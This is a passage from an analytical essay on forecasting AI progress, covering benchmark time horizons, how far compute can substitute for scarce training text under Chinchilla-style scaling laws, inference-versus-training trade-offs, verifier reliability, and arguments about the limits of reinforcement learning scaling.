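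A point on the index has no natural meaning, however. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart because Epoch chose those values, and nobody can tell from the number alone what a model 20 points higher could do. The steadiness of the trend also depends partly on the formula. One could replace C with a quantity that doubles every ten points, adjust the formula to match, and reproduce the benchmark scores just as well, but the same history would then look exponential instead of linear. The index does show how quickly models master tests that earlier models failed, and this has not slowed. If AI capability had plateaued, new models would keep getting nearly the same scores on tests that still had plenty of room for improvement.

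Both scales are also biased because they mostly use tasks with answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Training may therefore raise scores on both faster than it improves the ability to do other work.

### Time horizons on real work

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam tried to measure this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026). He compared METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real work inside those companies. Because METR had not measured the newest models, he estimated their horizons from their scores on Epoch's index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. In a second comparison, the extrapolation gave the best model available on 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times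 OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying real-work horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam added that OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

OpenAI's own *Research acceleration* lends him considerable support. It estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks without help, with tasks grouped by the hours of human work they would need. METR's formula turns these success rates into rough horizons if one treats each group as tasks of a single typical length, 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer.

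| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are the least reliable numbers here, since they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group. Even so, 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, and the slow growth matches his account. The 50% horizon grew much faster. It more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is not far from the pace of METR's chart. Agents got much better at tasks they used to fail but remained unreliable on short ones. How fast progress on real work appears therefore depends on the success rate chosen.

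The size of Naam's largest ratios is also doubtful because his 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated well beyond 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusted its own measurements, and relies on an index that was not designed to predict task lengths. At 50% success the gap is smaller. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, roughly seven times the horizon implied by OpenAI's October figures, though the two figures are for different models.

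METR had also warned readers to expect a gap. Its tasks are cleaner than real work, and it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked one outcome. METR's hours may also not be comparable to OpenAI's, because METR times people who are new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task it rates at two hours might take METR's testers most of a day. Part of Naam's gap would then come from measuring hours differently.

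Naam lists three objections to his analysis, including that Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure and that some tasks are impossible. The second could matter a great deal. No agent could complete some real assignments, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a system or the request is confused. If a fifth of assignments were like that, success could never exceed 80%, and the 80% horizon would stay close to zero however good the agents became. The data from real work would then have a hidden ceiling, as a benchmark with faulty questions does. METR's tasks have fewer such problems because METR checks them in advance.

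The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies that Naam studied, and there is some evidence of fast progress there. *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the company's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, its models, including unreleased ones, had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement, and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow. Naam's criticism concerns this difference between checkable tasks and real work, so another benchmark index cannot answer it. Success rates on Anthropic's own research tasks, of the kind OpenAI publishes,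 would be a better test.

The gap also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable time to correct. METR found a similar weakness in judgement in its November tests, when its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

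An open-ended scale can therefore falsely suggest steady growth, just as a bounded test can falsely suggest a plateau. If agents kept improving at checkable tasks but stopped improving at work that needs judgement, METR's original chart would continue in a straight line and Epoch's index might barely show the change. OpenAI's figures do not suggest that this has happened, since success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but they do suggest that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how much work an agent can reliably take over. Because OpenAI's success rates are percentages, they too will flatten as they approach the maximum share of the tasks an agent could complete, and forecasters will need longer tasks to see whether progress has continued.

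## How far one AI input can replace another

The trends in time horizons and in Epoch's index depend on growing inputs, and one of these, text, may run short. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2024 that developers were already using most of the text that was easy to get. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and pretraining compute grows fourfold. A shortage of text would stop progress only if developers could not make up for it with more of another input, most obviously compute.

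### Substitutes and complements

In economics, a production function is a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. A bakery can replace one brand of flour with another, but extra ovens do not make up for missing flour.

Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where they fall. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0.5 and data becomes 10% more expensive relative to compute, a developer will use about 5% less data per unit of compute.

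The constant-elasticity production function has the same σ at every combination of inputs:

Y = (s X^r + (1 − s) Z^r)^(1/r), with σ = 1 / (1 − r)

Y is the output, X and Z are the inputs, s is the weight of the first input, and r determines the elasticity of substitution, σ. When r equals 1, σ is infinite and the inputs add up, so they are perfect substitutes. They are perfect complements when σ is zero, because output then depends only on whichever input is scarcer.

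Suppose that two inputs have equal weight and that both start at 1, which gives an output of 1. If one input then grows while the other stays at 1, the formula gives these outputs:

| Elasticity σ | Output when one input grows 100-fold | Output when it grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50.5 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.76 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
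| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is at least 1, growth in a single input can raise output without limit. If σ is below 1, output may rise a long way, but it approaches a ceiling set by the fixed input. Substitution between AI inputs is therefore a reason to reject the forecast of a plateau only if σ is at least 1, because with a lower σ it only delays the plateau.

Estimates of σ can depend heavily on how inputs are measured. For labour and compute in AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives 2.58 with one measure of compute and roughly zero with another. Substitution between data and model size is easier to study because researchers can vary both in experiments.

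### Compute as the only driver

Many forecasts rely on a scaling law in which compute alone drives performance, rather than on a production function with several inputs. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025), for instance, treats effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) as the key input to AI. Its documentation lists the omission of data as a limitation.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses a production function whose inputs are the stock of computing power and the number of people in computing jobs. The exponents on these inputs, 0.2 and 0.8, come from the share of research organisations' value added that goes to wages. With an exponent of 0.2, computing power that doubles every two years contributes one doubling of output every ten years, which is how fast AI patents and publications grew. The paper's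 index of benchmark results grew much faster, doubling in about three years or less. The function fixes the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, so its fit to the data is not evidence that people and computers can replace each other to that degree.

A compute-only law can predict performance well only as long as developers increase model size and data together. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports a test of such a law on models whose ratio of parameters to data varied by more than five orders of magnitude. On models left out of the fit, the law's predictions were far worse than those of any other formula in the study.

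Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, had separated the two inputs. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

Loss is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text isn't fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text.

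"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that developers should increase the number of parameters and the number of training tokens in equal proportion. To test this, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used about as much compute as had been used for an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests.

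A compute-only law therefore rests on the unstated assumption that data will grow too. Since training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, this result implies that fourfold growth in compute requires twice as much data. Developers who followed the rule at the pace Kim and colleagues cite would need to double their text every year.

### The same loss from less data

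The formula can estimate how much compute would make up for missing data. The figures that follow are calculated from it, not measured in experiments. They start from Chinchilla and use the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the model-size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. Adding E gives a total loss of 1.94.

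Halving the data raises the data term to 0.198. To restore the original loss, the model-size term has to fall to 0.049, which takes 4.9 times as many parameters, or about 345 billion. Training this larger model on half as many tokens takes 2.5 times the compute. With a quarter of the data, the data term takes up nearly all of the permitted loss, so the model would need about 150 trillion parameters and 550 times the compute. Below 0.32 trillion tokens, the data term alone exceeds the permitted loss, so no model size can restore the original loss.

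These results depend heavily on the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. They also found more precise values for the 2022 constants in comments that Hoffmann and colleagues had left in their source file. The same calculation with each set gives:

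| | 2022 constants, rounded | 2022 constants, unrounded | 2024 replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed with half the data | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
| Compute needed with a quarter of the data | 550 times | 33 times | 3.7 times |
| Least data that can give the same loss | 0.32 trillion tokens | 0.27 trillion | 0.19 trillion |

Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 accounts for much of the difference. The rest comes from the original fit, in which the program that searched for the best constants stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. With the rounded constants, no model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, but with the replication's constants, a model of 2.2 trillion parameters could do so with about 6.7 times Chinchilla's compute.

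The replication deserves more trust, because it fits the data better and implies the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues found by two other methods. But its estimate for a quarter of the data is probably too optimistic, because the formula is least reliable when a very large model has to make up for very little text. The model in that calculation has about 0.33 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their main fit, and the formula describes these runs badly. Some had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute.

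Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, calculated the elasticity of substitution, σ, that the formula implies. If a and b are equal and a model's quality is measured as the inverse of its loss above E, then σ = 1 / (1 + a). With the average of the two 2022 exponents, σ is about 0.76, which makes model size and data complements by the economists' definition. The replication's exponents give 0.74.

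Two fits with nearly equal elasticities can disagree about whether training on a quarter of the data takes 3.7 or 550 times the compute. In the replication, which gives the lower figure, limited data accounts for just under half of Chinchilla's avoidable loss. With the rounded constants, it accounts for about two thirds. The more of the loss that comes from a shortage of data, the less a bigger model can reduce it.

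The exact floor is also a product of the formula rather than a measurement, because any formula that adds a separate data term has one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the recommended split of compute between model size and data holds up well. Predicting the loss itself is harder, and the formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate in compute, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026). In comparisons in *Skaling* (2026), a law that lets the effects of size and data interact usually had smaller errors.

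### Repeated text

Hoffmann's formula treats every token as new, but developers can train on the same text more than once. Each further pass, or epoch, uses more compute but no new data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much the extra passes improve a model. They trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs.

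Training on the same text four times worked nearly as well as training on fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion. Under the replication's constants, a larger model could close this gap with about a fifth more compute. Reaching the lower loss with a single pass over a quarter of the data would take more than four times the compute.

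Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R / R*))

By one estimate, four passes over a dataset are worth as much as a single pass over 3.7 times as many unique tokens, and 16 passes are worth as much as a single pass over 10.5 times as many. The estimate depends on a constant, put at about 15, that sets how quickly repeated tokens lose value. With that constant, even endless repetition could be worth no more than 16 times the unique data.

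Meta used 15 trillion tokens to train Llama 3. At 20 tokens per parameter, a single pass over that text suits a model with 750 billion parameters and takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If repeated text were as useful as new text, four passes would suit a model with 3 trillion parameters and take about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 16 times the compute, or two years of growth at fourfold a year.

Real training can stop improving before the formula's limit. After too many passes, a model overfits, meaning that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The formula cannot represent this because its loss never rises with more passes. Muennighoff and colleagues report that it badly underestimated the final loss of runs that failed in this way, such as some with 44 passes.

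Which text a developer repeats also matters. Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated the whole corpus, but they cite earlier work in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times did significant damage. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) likewise found that repeated text can make training less efficient even when it makes up only a tenth of the tokens. The largest model tested had 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect in frontier models is uncertain.

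Muennighoff and colleagues also found that replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower average scores on 19 language tasks. They estimated that a developer could double the data by adding code, then train on the combined data four times, for eight times as many useful tokens. To select better text, they used a language model to find the quarter of the documents that were easiest to predict. Training on those for almost two epochs improved results, but removing duplicated passages did not. Hoffmann's formula has no term for data quality, so it can't account for the possibility that a smaller corpus might be better.

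### Synthetic text

A developer can also use compute to generate new text with an existing model. The simplest method is to have the model paraphrase documents. The content stays the same but the wording changes, so a model in training cannot simply memorise the sentences.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, compared paraphrasing training text with repeating it, using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. They estimated how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth relative to a fresh one. This value depended on model size, the number of tokens per parameter and how much derived text the developer had already added, and the benefit levelled off as the corpus expanded. Compute also became a poorer substitute for data as models and corpora grew. Frontier models are over a thousand times larger than those in the study, so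 its results may overstate how much paraphrasing can help them.

Paraphrasing a document also cannot add facts missing from both the document and the model rewriting it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) accepts that firms can partly replace data with compute by generating synthetic text, but argues that this text cannot fully replace diverse real data on rare cases and new domains. The limit is looser where a program can check the answers. A model can attempt a mathematical problem many times, and the developer can keep only the correct solutions. Checking adds information the model did not reliably have about which attempts were right.

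### Training methods for scarce data

Standard training methods come from a time when text was plentiful and compute was scarce. Kim and colleagues asked what the best method would be in the opposite case, using only 200 million tokens of web text but as much compute as they could use.

With the usual methods, training for too many epochs caused overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation, fixed this. The best value for the largest models was over 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

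Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, known as ensembling, worked better still. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With an unlimited number of these models, the estimated loss was 3.34, or 3.27 after Kim and colleagues adjusted the training to suit ensembles. They estimate that if both the number of models and their size grew without limit, the ensemble would need 5.17 times less data than the standard method to reach the same loss.

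Kim and colleagues also trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. When they further trained models on mathematical text, an ensemble that used 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on all 73 billion, a data saving they put at 17.5-fold.

The fivefold figure compares estimated limits, so it describes what unlimited compute would achieve. Adding more compute would not help, because the loss levels off at a value that depends on the amount of data. The main experiments also used 75,000 times fewer tokens than Llama 3. Based on runs with more data, Kim and colleagues predict that the savings will persist at larger scales, but nobody has shown this at the size of a frontier model.

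Later work found more modest savings from single changes. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random parts of the input during training and estimated that this was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique data. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) tests a change to the standard network that uses extra compute on the same text. In a single pass at 50 unique tokens per parameter, the change saved 16% of the data for a model of 271 million parameters and 20% for one of 778 million. With three passes and twice as many tokens per parameter, it saved 41% for the smaller model. The method works only when there is enough unique data per parameter, so it would help least where text is scarcest, though today's models have far more than the minimum.

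Other methods save compute rather than data. In *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), sparse models, which have many of their connections switched off, matched the accuracy of ordinary models on repeated text with about an eighth to a tenth of the training compute. A developer short of data can therefore replace more of it with the same amount of compute.

### What the range depends on

Compute can therefore replace data only within a range, whose width depends first on how much data the developer starts with. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that many developers train small models on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends because small models are cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. With the replication's constants, a model trained on half as much text could reach the same loss with about 17% more parameters and roughly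 40% less training compute. The larger model would cost more to run, but the shortage of text would hardly matter. For a model that already has few tokens per parameter, making up for the same cut could take far more compute.

How far one input can replace another also depends on how much substitution has already taken place. The first few times training text is repeated, the repeats are worth nearly as much as new text, but the fortieth may do harm. Compute is most useful as a replacement for new text when existing text covers the subject or a program can check the results, and least useful for knowledge that nobody has written down.

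Better training methods can widen the range, but each cuts the need for data only once, while demand for data grows every year. If developers have to double their data annually, a fivefold saving lasts a little over two years, and a sixteenfold saving, the most that repeating data could give, lasts four. To avoid a plateau in pretraining for longer, they would have to keep finding methods that need less data, or use their compute elsewhere.

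The range also affects how much developers will want to spend. Hao and Merrill modelled a profit-maximising company with a fixed stock of text and found that cheaper computing leads it to spend less on training, because the data determines the best model size and better chips only make that model cheaper to train. This result depends on treating model size and data as perfect complements, a simplification they adopt even though they estimate σ at 0.76. A company that can buy further passes over its text, ensembles or synthetic text has more reason to keep spending, until those stop being worthwhile too.

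A shortage of text affects only one input, unlike the drag and heating that held back aircraft. It makes further progress through pretraining more expensive and might eventually end it, but the evidence on substitution makes a sudden stop less likely when new text runs low.

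## Post-training, inference and the theory of successive S-curves

Experiments on small models suggest that compute can replace training text within a range. The closest thing to a full-scale test began in late 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all having trouble with larger pretrained models. Over the next year, developers shifted compute to reinforcement learning and long reasoning. If these had been poor substitutes for a larger pretraining run, progress should have stalled.

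### From larger models to reasoning models

The reports did not explain what had gone wrong. Narayanan and colleagues saw no reason to doubt that companies had trained larger models and not released them, and they suggested several possible causes. Training runs spread over several data centres might have failed for technical reasons, or the new models might have been so close to GPT-4 that releasing them without months of further tuning would have been embarrassing.

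OpenAI released one very large model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* puts its pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's and tests whether the extra compute improved benchmark scores as much as expected. The expected scores come from extending the relation between compute and scores across eight text-only Llama 3 models from Meta, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released these models within eight months of each other, so better methods explain little of the difference between them. GPT-4.5 met or slightly beat the expected scores.

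GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicted, but that was not enough. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

By then, developers had found a cheaper way to improve their models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, improved post-training enough that a developer could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch's illustration, the cost of pretraining a model falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still costs $2 million.

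GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and outperformed GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks. Epoch concludes that it probably took less compute to train, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. But the comparison with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the company had changed how it used compute without reducing the total.

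The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster after April 2024 than before, and METR's time horizons also began to double more quickly.

This is good evidence against the view that AI progress must stop when bigger pretraining runs disappoint. It is weaker evidence that developers can get past a hard limit, because GPT-4.5 had not hit one. Pretraining still worked, but it had become the more expensive way to get the next improvement, as raising clock speeds had for chip makers. Reinforcement learning also has to start from a capable pretrained model, so it can replace some pretraining but not all of it.

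### Exchange rates between training and inference

Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Well before such models existed, researchers had measured how much inference compute can make up for less training. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero on the board game Hex. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and chooses each move by searching a tree of possible continuations. A larger tree makes the same trained network play better. On a 9 × 9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute needed about a fifteenth of the search compute to play equally well. Once the tree had shrunk to a single position, more training could not reduce the search compute any further.

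Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and search depends on how well the agent plays. For weak players, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 required about 40 times as much search. The range over which one could replace the other shrank as play approached perfection and disappeared at perfect play, because the agent needed a minimum amount of both. They also studied systems that write many candidate programs and keep one that works. For these systems, the range is much wider if an automatic test can check each program with little compute.

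*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, based on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with roughly 10²⁴ FLOP used 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with roughly 10²⁵ FLOP used about 111,000. The paper describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two counts differ only 14-fold.

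| Measurement | Cut in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, Hex | 10-fold | 15-fold |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, Hex, weak players | 10-fold | 40-fold |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, programs, costly checking | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, programs, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 10-fold | 14-fold, in tokens |

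The last figure counts tokens, and a model with fewer parameters needs less compute per token, so the increase in compute may be smaller. The models also differ in age and training method, so the comparison is less controlled than Jones's.

A rate for one answer is not enough to tell which option is cheaper, because a company pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) took this into account in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They gave competition math problems to a version of Google's PaLM 2. The model could use extra compute to revise its answer repeatedly or to produce many solutions for a verifier, a second model trained to judge each step. They compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once.

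If the alternative is a model M times the size, a developer can keep the smaller one and multiply its usual inference compute by

M + 3 (M − 1) × (training tokens / inference tokens)

for the same total compute. Suppose M is 14. If the model will produce only 0.16 tokens in use for every training token, the smaller model can spend about 258 times its usual compute per answer. If it will produce 22 tokens for every training token, it can spend only about 16 times as much.

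With extra inference compute, the smaller model generally did better than the larger one on easy and medium questions. On the hardest questions, the extra compute helped very little, and the larger model did better. Snell and colleagues concluded that pretraining compute and inference compute are not exchangeable one for one.

This is a problem for anyone who expects inference to prevent a plateau, since further progress depends on the questions a model cannot yet answer. Reinforcement learning partly solves it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do before with any amount of inference compute. Much of that improvement comes from teaching the model to use a long chain of reasoning well, so reinforcement learning and inference work best together.

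Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they train. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended Hoffmann's formula to a model that makes several attempts at each question:

loss = E + A / N^a + B / D^b + G / k^c

Here k is the number of attempts, and the loss measures how unlikely the model is to get at least one of them right. N and D are again parameters and training tokens. As k grows, the last term shrinks towards zero while the others stay the same, so under this formula further attempts cannot reduce the loss by more than G.

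Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters. For a fixed inference budget, the best model was much smaller than Hoffmann's rule recommends and trained on far more tokens, because a small model can make more attempts for the same money. A developer who plans to rely on repeated attempts will therefore want more training data, which is a problem if text is scarce.

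The largest reported saving comes from stopping training early and compensating with extra attempts at inference. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) reports that this cuts training compute by up to 92%, or more than twelvefold, with equal or better accuracy. The method saves compute overall only until the additional inference uses as much compute as the training it replaced.

All these trades have limits in both directions. In every half-year Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, although newer models could usually use more tokens before this happened. Models with more training compute also scored higher at every token budget. He compared gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models that OpenAI released together. The larger model, which had about nine times the training compute, gained five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming,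 but the smaller one gained more on a benchmark called tau2-bench.

### Imperfect checking

Making a thousand attempts is useful only if someone or something can pick out a correct one. Exam questions and computer programs often come with a reliable way to check them, but most work does not.

Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a wrong one with probability f. If the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

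p / (p + (1 − p) f)

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can be unreliable on hard ones. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, 98% of the answers it accepts are correct on a problem that the model solves 30% of the time, but only half are correct on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time. More attempts do not help, because wrong answers that pass the verifier accumulate as fast as correct ones.

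Narayanan and colleagues' own experiments support this. With a slightly imperfect verifier, performance on coding tasks in many realistic settings peaked at about 10 attempts and then got worse. Snell and colleagues had a related problem with a verifier they trained on an existing set of human judgements. Even choosing the highest-scoring of many answers exploited the verifier's mistakes, so they had to train it differently. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis, likewise finds that extra inference beats extra training when the scoring model is good and the task is easy enough.

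The millionfold increase in the table therefore applies to a small class of problems, such as formal proofs and programs with thorough tests. Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect this class to include many economically important tasks. Long reasoning depends less on an outside verifier during use, because the model makes a single extended attempt. But training the model by reinforcement learning still requires a way to score the results.

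### How well reinforcement learning scales

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives reasons to expect this source of progress to run out soon. Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, against compute on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so Ord infers that going from 20% to 80% would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

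A later chart for o3 is roughly consistent, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. The exact figure depends on how the lines are extended. Extending them in percentage points gives about 4,000-fold for the first chart and 7,000-fold for the second, while using log-odds, which correct for the ceiling at 100%, gives 11,000-fold and 4,500-fold. Ord's round number is near the upper end of these estimates.

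Ord then converts this into pretraining terms. The jump from one GPT generation to the next took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Ord takes that to be worth 1,000 times the inference compute, citing Jones as well as Villalobos and Atkinson, and concludes that matching it would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. This conversion is doubtful, because 1,000 is the top of the range that Villalobos and Atkinson give for tasks that need sequential reasoning. Jones's rate of 15 times the inference compute for every 10 times the training compute implies only 225. At that rate, the equivalent increase in reinforcement learning compute is about 50,000-fold, which is 20 times smaller than Ord's figure but still very large.

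Ord argues that reinforcement learning succeeded early on, despite scaling this badly, because it started from very little compute. Suppose it used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. OpenAI would have increased it tenfold while raising the total training cost by only about 9%. Once the two stages use equal amounts of compute, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

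In November 2025, Ord thought that developers might get another jump or two in reasoning ability from 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning. After that, he expected them to depend mostly on longer reasoning at inference. In an earlier essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he credited longer chains of thought with most of the improvement. In the case he examined, the reasoning model used about 30 times as many tokens. A company has to pay for those tokens on every task, so it cannot spread the cost over more users as it can with training.

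Epoch AI accepts much of this but considers the evidence limited, because Ord reads the slopes from a few points on company charts. Better training methods can also change the slopes. In one study that Epoch cites, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although at far smaller scale than o1 or o3. Doubling the slope would remove Ord's gap, since 100 times the reinforcement learning would then improve performance as much as 100 times the inference.

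Inference costs are also falling. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell threefold in eight months, or about fivefold per year. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5 to 10 times a year. Ruiloba Portilla found a median fall of 73 times a year in the cost of running a different set of benchmarks, so no single figure deserves much weight. But costs are clearly falling, so a task that is too expensive for AI this year may be affordable in two years. The newest capabilities will still be expensive when they first appear.

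Companies can also run more inference each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, companies could give every task 100 times as much inference in about three years if the number of tasks did not grow.

Unlike most who predict a plateau, Ord identifies a cause, the end of cheap increases from a small base. Epoch had seen the same cause, and in September 2025 it judged that the pace of growth in post-training could not last much more than a year. After that, Epoch expected developers to go back to larger training runs, while Ord doubted that they could keep turning more compute into more intelligence. Epoch's index still showed no slowdown in September 2026, which is consistent with both views because Ord had allowed for another jump or two.

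### A product of S-curves

In the theory of successive S-curves, a long exponential trend is a series of S-curves, one for each method. Each method improves quickly, then approaches its limit, and the next one takes over. The move from pretraining to reasoning resembles the move from piston engines to jets in this way. Whether the trend continues depends on whether new methods keep appearing.

Ge and colleagues turned the theory into a model of METR's time horizons:

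horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base term represents what pretraining and ordinary post-training provide, and the reasoning term represents training in chains of thought. Each follows its own logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. For a model without reasoning, the reasoning term is zero. The two terms multiply because reasoning training greatly improves a strong base model but does little for a weak one.

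Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version, a product of k logistic curves whose midpoints are equally spaced:

f(x) = S(x − α) × S(x − 2α) × … × S(x − kα), with S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

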